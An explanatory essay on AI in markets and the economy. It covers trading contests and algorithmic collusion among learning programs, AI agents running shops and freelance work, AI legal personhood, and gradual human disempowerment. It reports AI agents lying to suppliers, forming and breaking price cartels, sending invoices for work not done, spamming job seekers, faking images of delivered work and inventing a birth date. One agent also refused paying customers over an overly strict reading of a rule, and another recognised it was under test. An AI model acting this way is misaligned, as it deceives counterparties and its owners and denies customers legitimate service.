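The exchange's five-second pause was a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. Traders could still enter, change or withdraw orders during the pause, which gave buyers time to return. People had written the rule in advance, and a computer applied it because no official could have reacted quickly enough. People also decided which of the day's trades would count. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The SEC then introduced circuit breakers for every share in the S&P 500.

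Rules written in advance can prevent only the kinds of failure people foresee. Knight had a control that blocked orders too far from the market price, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the losses. Kirilenko and colleagues mention that in October 2014 the market for American government bonds had a sudden price swing similar to the flash crash, and they think such events may have become normal.

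### Why one machine can't easily beat everyone

A much more intelligent program would still have the problem that its own trades move the price. Albert Kyle, one of the researchers who studied the flash crash, published the standard model of this in 1985. In a simple version, an AI system works out that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110. Each million shares it buys raises the price by $1, and it pays the final price for all of them. If it buys *x* million shares, then

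profit in millions of dollars = (110 − (100 + *x*)) × *x* = (10 − *x*) × *x*

The system makes its largest profit, $25 million, by buying 5 million shares. If it bought 10 million, the price would reach $110 and the profit would be zero. Even a perfect forecast can therefore earn only a limited profit, however much money the system has.

Rivals reduce the profit further. The table shows what happens if several traders have the same forecast and each buys the amount that is most profitable given what the others buy.

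| Traders with the same forecast | Final price | Profit of each | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $105.00 | $25 million | $25 million |
| 2 | $106.67 | $11.1 million | $22.2 million |
| 10 | $109.09 | $830,000 | $8.3 million |
| 100 | $109.90 | $9,800 | $980,000 |

Because the leading AI companies are so close in capability, a machine that beat everyone in the markets would probably have rivals soon. A lead of a few months might still be enough to make a fortune, especially if the machine could make thousands of good forecasts in different markets. But it would constantly need new forecasts, because trading on each one uses up the profit available from it.

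Competition can't completely remove the profit from trading on research, as Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980. Suppose research on a company costs a fund $1 million a year. If the share price already reflected everything the research could find, the fund would lose that money, so it would stop. But if every fund stopped, prices would no longer reflect that information and the research would become profitable again. Prices must therefore stay wrong by just enough to pay for the research. AI could make research much cheaper and prices more accurate, but prices would not become perfect while research still cost something.

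The economist Robert Shiller, who won a Nobel Prize in 2013, considers the extreme case in *What is the financial singularity, and will it ever happen?* (2015). Computers would price everything correctly, and people would do best to leave all investment decisions to them. Some people think this is close. For example, one study suggested that a program could have copied Warren Buffett's success by taking certain little-known risks into account.

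Shiller's main objection is that real markets are nowhere near this state. Prices depend on stories that spread from person to person, and sensible investors have to allow for other people's crazy theories. He expects human judgement to drive markets "for the rest of our lives and beyond". He considers Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox a lesser obstacle, because even tiny profits could keep the computers running.

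That forecast is most likely to hold if people continue to choose their own investments. If most savers let AI choose for them, popular stories might matter less, although language models learn from human writing and could repeat the same stories. A financial singularity would also prevent any one machine from beating everyone else, because nobody can beat a market in which every price is right.

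### Language models with their own accounts

The programs in the flash crash followed narrow instructions. A language model with a trading account can also choose investments, and several public contests have tested how well such models do this.

In the first season of Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 ran in 2025, six models traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 each. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances ranging from $12,231 for Alibaba's Qwen3 Max to $4,126 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Together the models lost about 30 per cent of the money.

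Nof1 then gave eight models $10,000 each in four contests, in which they traded American technology shares for two weeks. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only 6 of the 32 results showed a profit, and that the models lost about a third of the money overall. In the contest where the models could see how their rivals were doing, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418, though both had the same instructions. Grok's result in that contest was the best of the series. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, said the models weighted different kinds of information badly, traded too often and traded at the wrong times.

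The University of Hong Kong ran a longer test, described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). Ten models started with $100,000 each and traded at live prices for six weeks, mainly in currencies. Qwen gained 9.9 per cent, while DeepSeek lost 15.1 per cent. The models that did best on tests of reasoning or programming were not necessarily the best traders.

Trading contests almost always have a profitable winner, possibly by luck. A blogger cited by ThinkAdvisor tracked 11 contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two. Qwen models won both Alpha Arena's first season and the Hong Kong test. That may reflect skill, but if all ten models in the Hong Kong test had been equally likely to win, Qwen would still have had a one in ten chance of winning again.

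The contests show that the language models of 2025 and early 2026 could not reliably make money by themselves, but the results are weak evidence about the stronger models released later in 2026. The contestants also lacked the private research and fast trading systems of a large hedge fund. Anyone whose AI beat the market would have good reason to keep it secret. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while".

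Banks and hedge funds already use language models to read news, draft memos and detect fraud. AI also advises them on where to put money, but a person generally makes the final decision.

### Collusion without an agreement

Trading programs might make larger profits if they learned not to compete. When two traders in the earlier example compete, each earns $11.1 million. If each bought only 2.5 million shares, each would earn $12.5 million. But if one bought only 2.5 million, the other could earn $14.1 million by buying 3.75 million. People usually need an agreement to resist the temptation to buy more, and competition law forbids such agreements.

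Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market to see whether trading programs could hold back without an agreement to do so. They extended Kyle's model so that in every round two or more programs trade a new asset whose true value they know. Other participants trade at random or respond only to the price, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders.

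The programs learn by a simple method called Q-learning. Each one keeps a table with an estimated value for every possible trade in every situation, where a situation consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the present asset's true value. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

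Here α is the weight given to new experience and ρ is the weight given to future profits. At first the program often trades at random to gain experience. Later it nearly always picks the trade with the highest estimate. The programs can't communicate, and they have no information that rivals exist.

Dou and colleagues found that the programs nevertheless learned to trade cautiously, and earned more than they would have under normal competition. When there was little random trading and many investors paid attention only to the price, the price showed whether everyone had held back. The programs made small trades after a moderate price movement and large trades after a big one, and the large trades worked as a punishment. In the example with two traders, one who stops holding back gains about $1.6 million once but loses about $1.4 million in every later round of full competition, so two rounds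 of punishment are enough to make it a bad choice.

When random trading was heavy, prices carried too little information for punishment to work. The programs still held back, but because of a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose large trades earn 10 on average, small trades earn 8, and α is 0.1. Leaving future profits aside, an unlucky loss of 40 cuts the estimate for large trades from 10 to 5. The program then switches to small trades and seldom tries large ones again, so it doesn't discover its mistake. A lucky gain of 60 raises the estimate to 15, but the program then keeps making large trades and soon learns their true value, so only bad luck has a lasting effect.

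In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement when the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, which fits a learning error especially badly. But other investors suffer the same harm whatever the cause, because prices become less accurate and it gets harder to trade without moving them. Regulators enforcing competition law mostly look for communication or shared intent, so they might have trouble acting against programs that had neither.

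This all happened in a simulation, with much simpler programs than a modern trading firm could build. Collusion also weakened as the number of informed traders rose, and real markets often have many. If collusion did happen in a real market, programs would be keeping prices wrong without anyone having chosen that outcome. The programs' owners would receive the extra profit, so they would have little reason to look for the cause.

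### Shared models and supervision

Many firms could also lose control of prices together if they relied on the same AI model. In Alpha Arena, Claude mostly bet that prices would rise, while Gemini was quite willing to bet that they would fall. Some trades would cancel out if funds used different models like these, but if most funds used the same one, they might all try to sell at once. In the flash crash, long-term investors' sales exceeded their purchases by only about $1.6 billion, which was more than the fastest traders would absorb.

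Regulators have similar concerns. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and make a market shock worse. It also considered whether a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI and how far they depend on a few suppliers. Neither body reported that AI had already caused a crisis.

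The International Monetary Fund suggested in 2024 that authorities might need new or modified circuit breakers for AI-driven trading. These would help with sudden crashes, which happen too fast for people to supervise directly. They would do little about the collusion that Dou and colleagues simulated, because a circuit breaker reacts only when prices move too much, and programs that collude by trading less aggressively make prices respond less to news.

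## AI agents running businesses and control of the ordinary economy

Running a shop is a better test than trading of whether AI could manage the ordinary economy, because trading happens entirely on computers, while a shopkeeper also has to find suppliers, restock the shelves and deal with customers who want discounts. Since 2025 several groups have given AI agents small businesses to run. The agents have improved quickly, but in December 2026 the best of them still couldn't make a profit from real customers.

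### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

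Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could get the same drink for free. Its biggest loss came from selling tungsten cubes, which employees had started ordering as a joke, for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into discounts. One pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when 99 per cent of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

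At the end of March, the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after attributing the episode to an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused it.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and compare prices in a web browser, but a person still had to approve every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

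Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these lost the full price of an item. Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared many blind spots.

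People had to correct some of the agents' decisions. Cash and Claudius were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, also tried to hire a staff member as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* were less friendly testers than Anthropic's staff. According to Futurism, the agent in their newsroom started with $1,000 and went broke ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) acknowledges that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit by then, even though its staff regularly stepped in to help.

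### Vending-Bench

Testing AI agents in real shops is slow and expensive, so Andon Labs also built a simulated one. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the original version, in which the better models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs where it forgot orders or misread a delivery date and never recovered. These breakdowns didn't tend to happen when the model's memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

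Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers cheat, others go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs. The table combines the leaderboard with Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from late September.

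| Model | Average balance after one year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The results leave out the cost of the models' own computing. A year's run costs about $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so both would still make a good profit after that cost.

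Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times the best model's score. The record has been rising by about $820 a month, and at that pace it would take nearly five more years to reach the human figure. Both the human figure and the five-year projection are uncertain, since Andon Labs did not measure what people actually earn and progress may accelerate.

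Newer models don't always do better. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised the test and remembered reading the paper about it. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers were traps and that complaints were exam questions, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. A low score may therefore reflect a model's suspicion of the test as well as poor business sense.

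Profit also came partly from dishonesty. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

In another version of the test, several models run competing machines at the same location. Each model paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After its rivals agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Reece (2026). The cut reduced its margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64, so it would gain by attracting even a few of its rivals' customers. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Its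 successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, so developers can apparently change this behaviour, though Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers.

### Businesses with real customers

Agents do much worse outside the simulation. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment that gave each of seven leading models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. Qwen 3.8 had sent strangers $12,431 of invoices for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Most of the agents chose to sleep for much of the time.

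Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, is a fairer trial. Three of the strongest public models each devised and started five businesses, with $1,000 for each, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and a browser, and that the rules banned unsolicited messages.

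| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | −$256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won by doing very little. It turned away paying customers because it applied the rule on 24-hour delivery too strictly. Fable's businesses, which sold funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, were more promising. But they spent heavily on advertising, and only 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on an advertisement bought anything, compared with about 4 per cent for businesses run by people. At the higher rate, Fable's revenue would have been about $1,640, and its loss of roughly $1,000 would have almost disappeared if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil. Three days is a short trial, since many human start-ups lose money for years, but the totals also leave out the cost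 of running the models.

### Freelance projects

Most workers do particular jobs for someone else, so an AI system could matter a great deal to the economy without being able to run a company. The *Remote Labor Index*, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures how well AI systems do such jobs, using 240 projects that freelancers completed through the website Upwork. The projects range from architecture and 3D modelling to video and data analysis, and half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

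In October 2025, the best AI agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026) reported that the record had risen to 4.17 per cent by June 2026 and that a Scale AI researcher expected no rapid improvement. Within a month, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent. 新智元 gives 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5.

The jump came partly from better models and partly from changes in how the agents were run. The new agents worked in a loop, with a second agent inspecting the work as a demanding client would and sending it back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while the others could spend up to $50. American export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, but even if it had failed all the rest, it would have scored 14.6 per cent.

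The projects were worth about $600 on average. A client who spent the full $150 on every attempt would pay about $930 for each acceptable result, and would still have to work out which results were acceptable. AI can't yet do that reliably. The automatic judges that the Center for AI Safety tried overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. On one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model could tell that they were fake.

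AI has not made freelancers unnecessary so far. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

### Who owns a business that an AI runs?

Better agents would still face a legal obstacle. In December's trial, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and Gemini 4 Neon twice invented a date of birth to get through a sign-up form. Such forms are designed for people to fill in, and by law an AI system generally can't own property, hold a bank account or sign a contract in its own name.

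An AI agent can do business on behalf of somebody else. Nearly every American state has adopted a 1999 model law under which software can make a contract that binds the person or company using it, even if no person reviewed the contract. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal made the airline pay.

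An owner can therefore already let software carry out transactions, set prices and decide where money goes. Ownership itself is harder to hand over, but the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015):

1. A person founds a limited liability company (LLC), an American type of firm with very flexible rules.
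2. The founder writes an agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The founder transfers money or other property to the company.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves a company with no human members.

The company would legally own its assets, but the AI system would control them. In many states, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern thinks the founder's agreement could override that rule, or that two such companies could own each other. Matthew Scherer, another lawyer, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts were unlikely to accept this reading of the statutes. The arrangement would be harder for large companies, because Delaware, where most of America's biggest firms are registered, requires every corporate director to be a human being.

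The most conventional workaround is for a human owner to sign whatever the AI recommends, which is legal almost everywhere. The owner could stop at any time, but might have little reason to while the business remained profitable.

Some people would rather change the law openly. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", and more than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea. *Of, for, and by the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) explains the main objection, that owners could use an electronic person to escape responsibility. If an AI with $1,000 of its own causes $1 million of damage, its victims can recover only $1,000, and the people who built it and profited from it lose nothing. Courts also can't imprison software, and a fine deters it only if its goals depend on money. Companies are legal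 persons too, but courts can punish the people behind them.

Salib and Goldstein (2024) make the opposite case in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that an AI system that can own nothing has little to lose from a conflict with people, and that it would gain more from trading peacefully if it could hold property and enforce contracts. The argument is reasonable for AI systems that have lasting goals of their own and can't take what they want by force. But these rights would also give them a legal way to accumulate the money that Bostrom feared a superintelligent machine would spend on hardware and influence.

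Some American legislators have already chosen a side. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

### Losing control without a takeover

People could keep every legal title and still lose control of the economy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how in *Gradual Disempowerment*. No machine in their account has to rebel or break a law. They reason as follows:

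1. States and firms depend on people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers.
2. This dependence gives people power beyond their votes. Workers can strike, taxpayers can leave, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.
3. AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in most of these roles, and competition pushes firms and states to use it.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
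5. Losses of influence in one area weaken people in others. A company that earns its money without workers, for example, can spend it on lobbying for rules that suit such companies.
6. In the end people can't correct the system, even if it no longer provides what they need to live.

The evidence for these steps is very uneven.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| States and firms depend on people | Strong. Workers still receive more than half of American business output. |
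| Dependence gives people power | Good for strikes and mutinies, disputed for whole political systems |
| AI replaces people in most roles | Strong in programming, weak elsewhere. The best agent failed more than four-fifths of the freelance projects. |
| Institutions then stop serving people | Conjecture, with partial precedents in oil states |
| Losses spread from one area to another | Some, since money already influences politics, but nobody has observed the whole process with AI |
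| People can't reverse it | Conjecture |

Oil states are the nearest precedent, because a government that lives on oil revenue needs less tax from its citizens. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) found that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. If the precedent holds at all, it suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes.

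Pensioners are a more everyday counterexample. Most no longer work, yet the American government spends about a fifth of its budget on Social Security, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state needs and who expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows how a state would treat a population in which hardly anyone was economically useful, because no state has had one.

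### Would owning capital protect people?

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, disputes the common argument that if AI did all the work, people would still own the machines and could live off the profits like well-paid landlords. Millidge argues that this arrangement wouldn't last, and compares human owners to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the wealth and had great political influence, but they lost their position to people who understood the new industries and reinvested their profits in them. Millidge expects nearly all humans to be in the aristocrats' position in an economy run by AI, because they would contribute nothing and couldn't follow what their property was doing.

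A small difference in growth rates could become decisive. Suppose people control 99 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year after their spending. AI systems control the remaining 1 per cent, spend nothing on themselves, and their wealth grows by 15 per cent a year. The AI systems' share would overtake the human share in about 50 years without any theft.

However, AI systems, unlike the industrialists who replaced the aristocrats, can't own anything unless a legislature changes the law or a court accepts something like Bayern's company. Until then, the 1 per cent in the example would also have human owners, so wealth would move from some people to others. Owners also don't have to understand a business to share in its growth. An aristocrat who sold his land and bought a few shares in every railway and cotton mill would have kept up with the industrialists on average.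 Anyone can now do much the same through an index fund, although the fastest-growing AI companies may stay private for years.

Millidge's argument is stronger about control than about income. Shareholders in large companies have long left most decisions to managers, and they protect themselves by reading accounts, hiring auditors and replacing directors. If only AI systems understood the business, they would also have to write the accounts and audit them. Owners might still receive dividends without knowing whether they were getting all they were owed. Property rights also depend on courts and police, so owners would not be safe if the state no longer had reason to protect them.

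### Aligned agents and voters

The strongest reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for research speed Kwa used, and who doubted Kulveit and colleagues' scenario in an online discussion of the essay. If developers can reliably make each AI system do what its user intends, without much extra cost, then people don't need to understand the economy themselves. They can ask their own AI agents whether they are losing influence and what to do about it, and the agents will advise them honestly and follow their instructions. On this view, the danger comes from AI systems that don't do what people intend, and gradual disempowerment isn't a separate problem.

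That condition is hard to meet. In Project Vend, adding an AI manager didn't protect the owner's money, because the manager had the same weaknesses as the AI shopkeeper. An owner whose adviser, accountant and auditor all ran on one model could have the same problem with much more at stake. Using models from different developers would help, unless those models had learned similar habits.

Obedient agents also don't solve the problems their owners create for one another. Vending-Bench instructs each model to maximise its bank balance, and the models that lied to suppliers were pursuing that goal. If every firm's agent advised it to replace its staff because its rivals were doing so, the advice could all be honest and still lead to an economy that few of the owners had wanted. People normally deal with such problems by making rules for everyone, so Greenblatt's reply works best alongside the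 reply that voters keep the power to make those rules.

Voters could use this power, for example, to forbid companies without human members, require people to command the police and the army, or tax the owners of machines. Such a tax would probably raise a lot of money. If capital's share of income reached 80 per cent, the level in Nordhaus's test, a 25 per cent tax on capital income would raise a fifth of national output. Even if output were no higher than it is now, that would be enough to pay every American about $19,000 a year.

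Kulveit and colleagues answer that votes have power partly because governments need people. A government that ignores an election today still needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to carry out its orders, and they can refuse. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed whoever was in office, a government could stay in power after losing an election with little human help. There is no evidence yet of a democracy failing in this way. But the risk doesn't require an economy run by AI, because a state could automate its police and army long before machines could run most businesses.
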